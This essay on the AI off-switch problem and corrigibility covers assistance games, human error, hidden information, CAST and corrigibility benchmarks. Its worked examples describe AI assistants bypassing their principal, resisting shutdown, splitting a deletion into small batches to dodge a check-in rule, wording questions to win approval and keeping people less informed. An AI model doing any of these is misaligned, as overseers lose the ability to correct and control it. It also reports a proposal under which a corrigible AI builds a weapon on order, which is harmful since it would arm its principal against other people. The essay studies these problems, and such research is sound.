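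This is persuasive as a diagnosis, since each failure Carey describes begins with an error in the model. But one of the main reasons to want an off switch is to guard against such errors, and an argument that assumes there are none can't replace that safeguard. Yudkowsky makes a similar point to Russell. A perfect rule for learning human values would produce an AI that didn't need correction but also wouldn't accept it. If the programmers had left out one line of the rule, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

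Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how hard the rule would be to write. Russell compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which nobody could guess but a short, provably correct method can compute. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values must be much simpler than the values themselves, but thinks nobody knows one that works. A designer could in theory let the AI consider every goal that a computer program can express, which would presumably include the right one, but reasoning over that many goals might well be impossible in practice.

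Russell also argues that the AI's final goal need not be perfect. People would probably still do far better than on their own if they got 99.9% of the value that an AI with exactly the right goal would provide. That is surely true, but Russell measures the error by how much value people lose, and a gap in the model can leave them worse off than before, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ranking example. Yudkowsky expects any rule people can currently state to lead to a goal far from human values.

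### Whether the AI would resist now

Russell bases his remaining objection on the off-switch result. Staying on to keep learning is an action, so the AI can propose it and wait for an answer. If staying on is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. If it might do harm, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, an uncertain AI does better to ask. On this argument the AI has no reason to resist, but the argument applies only to an AI that trusts people to refuse the right things. Carey's faulty AI took a detour because it expected them to get this wrong.

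In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence, which should raise an AI's estimate of the chance that carrying on will lead to catastrophe. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, even a modest rise could make shutting down the better choice. An AI that cares about human wishes may also object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. Thorstad says that anyone who concludes the AI would resist anyway must assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and that this assumption needs its own defence. He suggests that an AI could sometimes fail to do what people want without being willing to do them grave harm.

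Thorstad's argument is strongest for gross errors, since an AI has overwhelming evidence that people don't want to die. Carey's faulty AI is confused in the way Thorstad describes, and shouting at it would not help. But Carey shows only that such an AI is possible. The MIRI argument also allows for an AI that takes the warning seriously. This AI drops the plan that alarmed people and looks for a better one, without concluding that it should shut down.

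A reader commenting on *updated deference* questions whether the AI would gain anything by staying on. *Updated deference* compares what the AI could achieve with what people would achieve after shutting it down, as if they would then have to work without an AI. They would probably repair the AI and restart it. An AI that expected its replacement to be just as capable and better informed would have much less reason to resist. But it would have to trust the repair, and an AI with a wrong goal would consider a replacement with the right goal worse.

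Learning may also take so long that its end hardly matters for now. People's wishes change. A manager who loses a lawsuit over a missing document, for example, will start to care about old mail. An assistant that allowed for such changes would always have something left to ask, so uncertainty could keep AIs deferential for years while researchers look for a better approach. This reply doesn't help with an AI that is overconfident from the beginning.

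### Keeping the range of goals wide

The most practical response to misspecification is to have the AI consider more goals than it seems to need. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out things the human cared about, and others a model with irrelevant extras. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and people could be better off with a robot that always followed orders. The robots with extra features obeyed more, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

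In the inbox example, a little breadth would be enough. The assistant valued losing the guarantee at +2. If it gave the true value of −50 even a 4% chance, the expected value would fall just below zero, and asking would be worthwhile if it carried no penalty. With a 1-point penalty for asking, the chance would have to be about 23%. Whether designers can choose starting beliefs that reliably favour deferring is still an open question, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

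An AI can consider a huge range of possible goals and still leave out the one the person actually has. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, every possible goal was a plan for a structure. If a player had wanted the site left empty, the assistant could have interpreted her breaking the blocks it had placed only as a sign that she wanted a different structure.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the range of possible goals grow during a conversation. A shopper might first ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake is for twelve people, then rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, drops those that no longer fit, and compares the rest in pairs to find the most likely. The agent can ask about any goals it is still unsure of. Designers therefore do not have to list every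 goal in advance, and a protest can add one that nobody had thought of. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method will eventually find the right goal.

One of their tests used 30 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for goals. When the right answer was certain to be among 20 candidates, the pairwise method picked it every time. When the system had to generate ten candidates itself, the method was right only a third of the time, about the same as simpler methods. The difficulty was getting the right answer onto the list. The guarantee would hold for an inbox assistant built this way only if the language model generated the possibility, perhaps after a puzzling refusal, that someone might still need a supplier's old paperwork.

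## Human error, unequal information and other gaps in the proof

The off-switch proof can fail even when the AI's list of possible goals includes the right one, because the proof also assumes that the human never answers wrongly and knows everything relevant about the proposed action. It also assumes that the AI values what it could learn from her, and that she can say which of two options she prefers.

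### When the human answers wrongly

Suppose the office manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the deletion would do harm. If the 4,000 messages are junk, she approves with probability 1 − e and gains 10 points. If the guarantee is among them, she approves by mistake with probability e and loses 50. The expected payoff from asking is then:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−50) × e = 9 − 14e

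Deleting at once is still worth 4, so asking is better only while e is below 5/14, or about 0.36.

This limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident. If it has read most of the mail and puts the chance of harm at 1%, asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4e and deleting at once is worth 9.4. It should then ask only if she is wrong less than about 5% of the time.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who approves an action with payoff U with this probability:

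1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures how error-prone the manager is. She is almost always right when β is near zero, and her answers become close to random as it grows very large. If β is 10, she refuses a harmless clean-up 27% of the time but approves the loss of the guarantee only 0.7% of the time, and asking her is worth about 6.5 points. Asking remains better than deleting at once until β reaches about 39, when she refuses 44% of harmless clean-ups and approves 22% of harmful ones.

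For an AI whose belief about U follows a bell curve, they derived a formula for the gain from asking:

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the average of the AI's belief and σ² is its variance, a measure of uncertainty. S is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of approving rises with the payoff. C is the probability that she overrules what the AI would have done alone. Asking therefore helps when the AI is unsure and her answers follow the payoff closely, but not when the AI leans strongly one way and expects her to overrule it often.

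A bell curve fits the inbox example badly because the deletion is worth either +10 or −50. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and allows any pattern of human error. It treats an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. The AI's best choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average payoff if good, its average payoff if harmful, the chance that she approves a good action, and the chance that she refuses a harmful one.

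Separating the two kinds of mistake matters a good deal in the inbox:

| How the manager answers | Harmless clean-ups she refuses | Harmful clean-ups she approves | Expected payoff from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Wrongly one time in five | 20% | 20% | 6.2 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

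If a manager approves everything, asking her is worth exactly as much as deleting at once. Her approval protects nothing, but the assistant has no reason to avoid her unless asking itself has a drawback. Wrong refusals make asking worse than acting. An AI of this kind bypasses people because it expects them to block things it thinks they would want.

Human error weakens the off-switch result but doesn't overturn it, because an uncertain AI still has a reason to ask anyone whose judgement is good enough. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which an agent defers only if its uncertainty outweighs the irrationality it sees in the human. Defenders can argue that an AI serves a person well by overruling her when her judgement is very poor, but this depends on the AI estimating her error rate correctly. If the assistant thinks the manager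 errs 40% of the time, it expects only 3.4 points from asking, so it deletes the mail. If she actually errs 5% of the time, asking would have been worth 8.3 points.

### Why rare mistakes can be enough

Neth argues that if an AI is confident enough, even very rare human mistakes remove its reason to defer. When Rob was 90% sure that Alice would like the expensive hotel, asking her was worth only half a point more than booking at once (40.5 versus 40). If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

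Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time and Rob hears her refuse. He should be about 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. But a hotel she likes is worth 45 points on average, while one she dislikes loses her only 5, so booking still has an expected payoff of nearly 3. Rob would book it despite her refusal.

Deferring to someone is different from learning from her. The value-of-information theorem covers an agent that hears an answer and then chooses freely. Under those conditions, Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer, because he can ignore it. In the off-switch game, her refusal is final, and Rob wants to avoid being bound by it.

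Neth argues that the same problem arises at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough, which matters because a rate above 1% may sound pessimistic for a yes-or-no question. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie to him, deceive herself about what she wants, or answer strategically. An AI designed to assume that people's answers are always accurate would do badly at anything that requires understanding people. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often mislead one another.

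Rob is probably right about the hotel, so his choice may look reasonable, and Neth accepts that it is if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly in advance, and choosing the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend the approach against criticisms like these. They model the human as error-prone and argue that she has no incentive to lie to an AI that is trying to give her what she wants. This is a fair answer to the worry about strategic lying, at least with one human and one AI, but it doesn't help with mishearing or self-deception. They also prove only that an AI must be uncertain to defer to an error-prone human. Whether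 an uncertain AI does defer depends on the model's numerical values. Neth's argument therefore refutes the claim that an uncertain AI will always defer, although such an AI might still defer nearly all the time.

### When the AI has seen something the human has not

In the original game, the human knows exactly how good the proposed action is. An office manager often can't judge this, because her assistant has read mail she hasn't opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. Both still want the same payoff, and the human makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

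In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI writes code to do the job, which turns out to be either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the AI knows which it has written. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

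| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, the user faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she approves. Since each version is equally likely, the expected payoff is 1.

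The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and checks with the user only about modern code. Legacy code earns an average of 1. When the AI asks about modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies does as well.

The user makes no mistakes here, but the AI still bypasses her whenever it has legacy code. If it asked, she would refuse on version 1.0 for fear of a crash that legacy code cannot cause. If she saw the code, she could avoid this needless refusal, and always asking would be worth 2 points, the maximum in this game.

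However, giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to ask every time. If she sees the whole number, she can approve type B on version 1.1, where it works, and block it on version 1.0, where it does serious damage. But if the AI also asks about type A, she will block that on version 1.0 as well, although it would have worked. The AI therefore does best to run type A without asking, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3.

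### Why a little communication can reduce asking

The obvious remedy is to let the AI explain what it has seen. Garber and colleagues show that this never lowers the best achievable payoff, but letting the AI explain only a limited amount can make it check with the human less often.

The inbox assistant can illustrate why. Suppose it wants to empty a folder that holds supplier mail, customer mail or newsletters. The manager is away and cannot see which, but only she knows whether the company is expecting an audit, has finished with its supplier or has finished with its customer. All nine combinations are equally likely, and emptying the folder has these payoffs:

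| | Supplier mail | Customer mail | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit is coming | −20 | −20 | −1 |
| The supplier's contract has ended | +5 | −2 | +4 |
| The customer's project has ended | −2 | +5 | +4 |

If the assistant can send only the question "May I empty the folder?", it should always ask. The human will approve unless an audit is coming, which gives an average payoff of 1.56. Deleting newsletters without asking would lower the average to 1.44.

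Now suppose the assistant can attach one of two labels to its question. If it asks every time, two kinds of mail have to share a label, and the best average is 1.78. It can average 1.89 by deleting newsletters without asking, which leaves one label for supplier mail and one for customer mail. With a third label, the manager would know exactly what was in the folder, so always asking would again be best, with an average of 2.

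This effect can be extreme. A longer 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* constructs games in which one extra message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the payoff. If the human can instead tell the AI everything she has observed, the AI never needs to ask.

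Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be a problem even though the AI does so only when it benefits her on average, because the payoff in the model may only approximate what she wants. If the assistant's figures for newsletters omit something the manager cares about, she gets no chance to object.

They also considered a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask her. For such a person, better information can lead to worse results, so an AI that could choose what to show her might have a reason to keep her less informed. This problem is more serious for check-ins because they depend on the AI to describe its own proposal.

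The theorem that an AI always does best to defer to a perfectly rational human fails when the two have different information. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether games like theirs are common in the real world. Benavoli and colleagues accept that different beliefs about the world undermine their own guarantees too, and leave the problem to future work. Other researchers have stopped relying on the AI's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a human should use her limited capacity for oversight, without asking the AI to learn her preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the AI's task and claims that this avoids the problem whatever the human and the AI each know.

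The best reply within the original approach is for the AI to explain more. An assistant can't relay the contents of 4,000 messages, but in the folder example three labels were enough. The assistant probably needs to report only the differences that would change the manager's answer, such as whether the folder holds anything from a supplier.

### When the AI might not want the answer

Neth also questions whether the assumptions behind I. J. Good's value-of-information theorem would hold for an AI:

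- The AI maximises expected payoff. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an AI that follows one may refuse free information because it could be misleading.
- The AI assigns an exact probability to every possibility. Designers might prefer an AI that works with ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin, but such an AI may also turn down free information.
- The AI is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation, so a real AI would probably only approximate it. A sensible AI would also allow for faults in its own reasoning.
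- Learning changes only the AI's beliefs. In practice, Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and he might even gain by making her easier to please.

For the first objection, Neth cites a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent can give extra weight to bad outcomes. One version starts with the worst possible payoff, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much.

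Suppose the inbox assistant follows this rule and the manager answers wrongly 40% of the time. If it asks, the worst outcome is −50. Its 96% chance of avoiding that adds 50 × 0.96², or 46.1, and its 54% chance of gaining 10 points adds 10 × 0.54², or 2.9. Asking therefore scores −1, while leaving the inbox alone scores 0. If the assistant heard a yes, it would score deletion at about +2 and go ahead. It avoids asking because it predicts that the answer might lead it to take a risk it would now rather avoid.

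This assistant neither asks nor deletes the guarantee. An AI that avoids information is dangerous mainly when it would choose to act without an answer.

Defenders also have a strong reply for the original game, where the human is always right and has the final say. Whatever the value of U, waiting gives at least as good a result as acting or switching off. The AI doesn't need exact probabilities or a rule of maximising the average to work this out, so cautious decision rules give it no reason to avoid waiting for her decision. Neth notes in a footnote that if the human's decision takes effect automatically, the AI's reason for refusing to defer is that her answer may be misleading. Doubts about the value of learning apply instead when the AI hears her answer and then decides for itself.

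Benavoli and colleagues reply to several of these points. They argue that an AI can use exact probabilities to learn about a person whose own preferences are imprecise. To address the difficulty of updating, they simulated 1,000 cases in which an AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons made by a human. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her. Three methods that tracked uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy made broadly similar decisions, so rough updating was much better than none. But Benavoli and colleagues accept that researchers still don't know how an AI should keep updating its beliefs as the world changes.

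Neth is asking about a guarantee, and a simulation of typical cases cannot restore one. He sees a dilemma, because strong assumptions allow interesting proofs about AIs that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover more AIs but prove little about them. He also thinks occasional failures matter, because an AI that fails to ask even once might do something irreversible.

Neth's objections overturn the claim that any uncertain AI must value asking, but they don't show that real systems would avoid asking. He grants that nothing in the design of current AI models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected payoff, which makes it hard to apply either the theorem or his objections to those models.

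### When the human cannot rank the options

A person has *incomplete preferences* if there are two options she cannot rank, meaning she prefers neither but doesn't think they are equally good. The manager might feel this way about a clean-up that would make her inbox much tidier but her records noticeably worse.

Suppose she rates the clean-up at +10 for tidiness and −8 for record-keeping. To answer yes or no, she has to weigh one against the other, and the weights may vary with her mood. If tidiness gets half the weight, the clean-up scores +1 and she approves; if it gets 40%, the clean-up scores −0.8 and she refuses. Both answers are honest, but an assistant that assumes her weights are fixed has to treat one of them as a mistake.

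Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person can look error-prone when she is forced to choose between options she cannot compare. The consequences are worst when the AI is certain what she wants, because deferring to someone it thinks makes mistakes is then never its best option. Benavoli and colleagues believe that the usual way of training AI models on human ratings has this flaw, since raters generally have to pick the better of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable.

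Their remedy is to let people say so. The AI then learns several payoffs for each option, such as one for tidiness and one for record-keeping. It might rule out an option only if another beats it on both. They prove that if the human is rational, neither acting nor switching off ever beats waiting in this sense.

Incomplete preferences therefore weaken the result, though the repaired theorem recovers most of it. The original theorem showed that waiting is the single best choice for an uncertain AI, while the repaired one shows only that no other choice is better. When the AI cannot rank its options, it takes no action, which is safe when it is handling old mail but less safe when it is driving a car in traffic. Learning several payoffs is also harder than learning one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect the extra uncertainty to make the AI defer more often.

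### A shutdown order that no task can outweigh

The same paper proposes a different change for shutdown orders. Ordinary payoffs are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any loss. Suppose an AI values obeying a shutdown order at 100 points and finishing each task at 10. It would shut down rather than finish one task, but ignore the order if it could finish eleven. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every outcome in which the AI obeys would then be infinitely good, and it would have no reason to prefer useful work to useless work.

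*Non-Archimedean* preferences allow one consideration to outrank another however much of the other is at stake. Benavoli and colleagues use a *lexicographic* ranking. The AI first compares its options by whether they follow the human's instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers how well they accomplish the task only to break ties. If the manager orders a shutdown, no amount of inbox tidying can justify carrying on. If she hasn't ordered one, the AI has no reason to cause one and can work normally.

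They recommend building this ranking into the AI because learning it from examples would be difficult. The examples would have to record whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time. Without that information, an AI could learn a general liking or dislike for being shut down, and then try to cause or prevent a shutdown.

Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an AI with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown order is easier to handle because its meaning is clear, as long as something can take over safely, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off. A similar difficulty could still arise if ordinary actions slightly changed the chance that the AI would receive the order, since even a tiny change would outrank the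 whole task. They leave the question of how to implement such a ranking in a real system for later work.

They also assume that people are never mistaken about whether they want a shutdown, though people do order shutdowns in a panic. An AI with this ranking would obey even if it were sure that the order was a mistake. It would obey because its designers chose that ranking, whereas the off-switch result was meant to show that uncertainty about what humans want could be reason enough to obey.

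## Asking as a built-in rule or a trained goal

Designers can also tell an AI to check with its principal before certain steps, or train it to care about its principal's control over it. Either way, the AI should ask even when it is sure what its principal wants.

### Do what I mean and check

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd proposes a design called "do what I mean and check". The AI's central goal is to follow its principal's instructions as she intended them. It checks with her before acting when the consequences would be large or her meaning is unclear. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd contrasts this design with learning human values, the approach behind assistance games. Herd's AI learns only what people tend to mean by what they say.

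Herd's model for how such a system should behave is a good employee. Before she prepares a report for the first time, she repeats back to her boss which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When he tells her to set up a European division, she shows him the possible plans before committing the budget, because each plan would close off different options later. Even if she is certain that he needs a holiday, she asks before clearing his calendar for a month.

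The AI must care about its principal's future instructions as well as her existing ones. Otherwise it might stop her from interrupting the current task. But an AI that cares about future instructions also has a reason to stay switched on to receive them, which conflicts with shutting down on command. It might even seize power so that it could carry out any order. Herd acknowledges these problems and expects developers to find them by questioning the AI while it is still too weak to do much harm. This approach requires AI to take months or years to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

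Herd estimated that language models already understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. Even at 90%, an assistant given ten instructions a day would misread about one of them, so checking is very important.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, set out the problem of building an AI that accepts correction. Their corrigible AI would shut down on request. In Thorstad's summary, it would also avoid deceiving people, preserve safety measures such as a shutdown button, and repair them if they broke. The appeal, according to Nayebi (2026), is that designers would not have to specify all of human morality, because they could correct the AI if it went wrong.

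Soares and colleagues tried to add this property to an AI that also had an ordinary task, starting with shutdown alone. If the AI values finishing the task more than being shut down, it resists shutdown. If it values shutdown more, it switches itself off at once or behaves alarmingly so that someone else will. It therefore has to be indifferent between the two. They achieved this in a toy problem, but the solution was too fragile to rely on.

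Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that an AI that cares about making paperclips, or about making the world good, has a reason to keep going that works against its willingness to stop. His alternative is *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST), in which corrigibility is the AI's only goal. As Potham and Harms describe it, such an AI aims only to keep its principal able to understand, guide, correct and stop it. It does ordinary work because ignoring instructions would reduce the principal's control over it. It asks for advice before irreversible or ambiguous steps, so that mistakes the principal cannot undo don't accumulate.

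If an AI given the earlier request to "maximize company profits" adopted profit as its own goal, it would have a reason to resist later changes, since a new goal would probably mean less profit. The CAST assistant first asks about timing, methods and harm to outsiders. Her answers could rule out plans she would regret, such as cutting maintenance to improve one quarter's figures. Finally, the assistant says it will make sure she can change or stop the objective at any time. This last step is probably the most important, because an AI that only wanted a precise target might ask the same questions.

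CAST doesn't require the AI to ask every time. In another of Potham and Harms's examples, an AI finds a refrigerator door open. If its principal wanted the food to get warm, she can open the door again, but she can't undo spoilage, so the AI closes the door and tells her afterwards. In a third example, the principal orders the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, but it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI was pursuing an aim of its own.

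Harms also distinguishes corrigibility from obedience. Suppose a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with an AI after it shuts down. An obedient AI ordered to shut down would simply comply, while a corrigible AI would warn its principal about the spy before shutting down.

### An assistant that is certain and wrong

The designs differ most when an AI is certain but wrong about what its principal wants. The inbox assistant in an earlier example valued losing the guarantee at +2 points when the true value was −50. It was certain of that figure and expected the manager to refuse by mistake.

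| Design | What decides whether the assistant asks | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Whether her answer would improve the result, according to its model of her wishes | Deletes the messages, because it expects her refusal to make things worse |
| Do what I mean and check | Whether her meaning is unclear or the step is consequential | Asks, because the deletion is permanent, and obeys if she refuses |
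| CAST | Whether she could still correct a mistake afterwards | Asks, because she could not get the messages back, and tells her what it has found |

Under either of the last two designs, the assistant may still believe that the guarantee is clutter, but that belief no longer determines whether it asks.

Both designs still depend on the assistant's other beliefs. If it were wrongly certain that the mail program kept permanent backups, it might treat the deletion as a small, reversible step and not ask. But a designer can check whether backups exist much more easily than whether an AI has understood what someone values.

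Built-in asking also has a downside when the AI is right. Suppose each question subtracts 1 point and the designers require one before every permanent deletion. With the payoffs used earlier, the rule loses the manager half a point when the assistant correctly puts the chance of harm at 1%, but gains her 4 points when the assistant has misjudged the guarantee. The rule therefore benefits her overall if the assistant makes that mistake in more than one case in nine. If the mistake did more damage, the rule would be justified at a lower error rate.

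### What counts as consequential

A rule that an AI must ask before taking consequential steps needs a definition of "consequential", and a capable AI may satisfy the definition while defeating the rule's purpose. If the rule covers deletions of 100 messages or more, an assistant trying to empty an inbox of 4,000 can delete them in 41 batches of at most 99 without ever asking. It could also ask every time but word its questions to get a yes.

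Designers could instead let the AI judge which steps matter. According to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), clear rules are predictable but can "lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", whereas judgement can adapt to new situations. But an AI that misunderstands what its principal wants may also misjudge which steps she would want to hear about.

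It is also unclear how far the AI should go to work out what someone means. Suppose the operator of a new and very powerful AI excitedly tells it to distribute a cure for ageing, and imagines helicopters spraying the cure over cities. The AI could send the helicopters, or use aeroplanes because they are more efficient. It could warn him that other governments might react rashly, or remind him that he had planned to start with something smaller. Any of these might count as doing what he meant. Critics of Herd's proposal argue that nobody has defined that phrase precisely enough, and that a powerful AI with the wrong definition could cause a catastrophe.

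Herd considers the design a stopgap. An AI that misreads a complicated request may still understand "stop", so people could halt it and rephrase the request. The critics reply that an AI that badly misunderstands instructions may ignore "stop" too, so they want a separate shutdown mechanism.

CAST handles the 41 batches better. An AI that cares about the manager's ability to correct it gains nothing by splitting up the deletion, since she loses the mail either way. This works only if the AI really has that goal. Combining the two approaches would probably be more dependable. The mail program would block the most obviously dangerous actions until the manager approved them, and the AI would use its judgement to ask about others.

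### When asking competes with other goals

AI companies generally give their models many goals at once. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to support human oversight but also relies on Claude's own sense of what is good. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* criticises this mixture. Claude and people may agree about what is good in today's world, but if future versions search hard for improvements that seem good to Claude, people may not like what those versions find.

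Harms also objects that the other goals may wear away the corrigibility. He imagines an AI that is 99% corrigible but also cares 1% about paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would serve the paperclip goal extremely well and corrigibility badly, while helping researchers remove the paperclip goal would do the opposite. Harms says nobody knows which goal would prevail. *0. CAST*, the overview of his original essays, therefore advises against training corrigibility as one goal among many.

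Designers might instead alter the AI's other goals so that it gains nothing by resisting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to do this for nearly any goal. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving up any reward, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because the prediction already assumes the goal stays the same, preventing a change adds nothing. The AI must also choose each action by its prediction alone, without looking further ahead, presumably because a long-term planner could still gain by protecting its future goals.

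Hudson argues that the new goal doesn't reduce the AI's performance, and reports that it produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models prompted with it. If the method also works in more capable agents, Harms's insistence on a single goal may be unnecessary. But an AI has far fewer ways to avoid correction in a grid world than on an office network.

### Whether training can produce the goal

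Developers train models by rewarding behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI that accepts shutdown in every training exercise may care about its principal's control, or it may only have learned which response is rewarded. Harms therefore wants developers to distrust a model's statements about itself and train it on its behaviour.

Harms originally hoped that a mostly corrigible AI would be good enough, because it should help its developers find its remaining faults, or at least let them look. Each round of corrections would then bring it closer to full corrigibility, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described this basin earlier. *The Veto Variable* summarises Christiano's view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly lead an AI to a stable form of corrigibility.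 Harms is less hopeful about ordinary training. He thinks practice on almost any hard task teaches an AI to protect itself and gather resources, so developers will get corrigibility only if they aim for it.

Harms debated the plan with Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI. Both expect disaster if companies rush to build superintelligence, and both would like such an AI to be corrigible. Harms argues that CAST would remove one of the many obstacles to safety, so companies that insist on going ahead should at least try it. Gillen thinks it would barely help, because developers would find and patch failures of corrigibility one at a time, which he considers a poor way to engineer something so dangerous. If researchers understood AI much more deeply, he would favour building in corrigibility over human values.

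Harms has since conceded much of Gillen's case. He now thinks the basin is a misleading picture, because fixing the last faults in a nearly corrigible AI might require an almost entirely new system, which could undo the earlier progress.

Harms also expects developers to run out of useful warning signs early. A mechanic who hears an engine grinding can adjust it until the noise stops, but may have to drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone. With a superintelligent AI, the equivalent test could be catastrophic. Developers with a good theory of how AI minds work would know what else to check, but he thinks they don't have one.

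An error in Harms's own mathematics shows how easily a trained goal could differ from the intended one. He had proposed measuring the power an AI gives its principal as the difference between two averages:

- how well the AI serves a randomly chosen goal when she asks for it while really wanting something else
- how well that same goal turns out when she asks for what she really wants

The first average is high if the AI responds to what she says. But the AI can also raise the difference by making the second average very low. It would do this by ruining the world, as judged by as many goals as possible, whenever people asked for what they really wanted, which they nearly always do. Harms has abandoned the formula and added warnings to his essays. He and Potham had proposed several training methods, including rewarding an AI according to a formal measure of corrigibility.

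He still considers corrigibility a better target than human values because it is simpler and developers have a better chance of recovering if they narrowly miss it. After these concessions, though, the main argument for CAST is that the alternatives look worse.

### Who gives the orders

Check-ins can catch a principal's mistakes, but they don't make an obedient AI safe when its principal wants to do harm, because that person will simply say yes. Harms accepts this. He thinks that if a CAST AI's principal ordered a biological weapon, the AI should confirm several times that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. In their training examples, Potham and Harms label an AI's refusal to write a Holocaust-denial pamphlet as the wrong behaviour.

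Harms replies that most people who use the AI would not be its principal. A company could be the principal and tell the AI to serve the public within limits, so the AI would refuse a customer who asked for a weapon. This would not protect against a malicious company. Potham and Harms therefore call for certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that apply whatever the principal says. Those limits would presumably have to operate outside the AI, since an AI that cared about enforcing them would no longer have a single goal.

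*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes combining deference with ethical limits on misuse as an unsolved problem. Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that people succeed at making AI follow instructions but fail to handle the resulting power safely. He would not want to be a principal, because that would make him a target. An AI with values of its own might refuse a tyrant's orders, but if those values were wrong, it might also refuse to let anyone fix them.

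### What researchers have tested

Harms told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "basically no empirical research on corrigibility has been done" and that a single researcher could build the missing benchmark. If he meant corrigibility in general, the first claim was too strong, because Perez and colleagues had published test questions about it in 2022.

Many of these tests are multiple-choice. In an example from *Curveball Steering* (2026), a model chooses between cooperating fully with changes to itself and resisting changes that might diminish its functions. Such questions measure only a model's stated choices, not its actual behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used Anthropic's corrigibility benchmark as the closest measure available, but acknowledged debate about its limitations.

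The answers can still be informative. *STR* (2026) used 716 of the questions from Perez and colleagues to test Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The model scored 93% on questions about becoming more helpful, honest and harmless, but only 54% on questions about becoming less so. It apparently accepts corrections more readily when they fit the values it already has. A corrigible AI in Harms's sense would accept both kinds from its principal.

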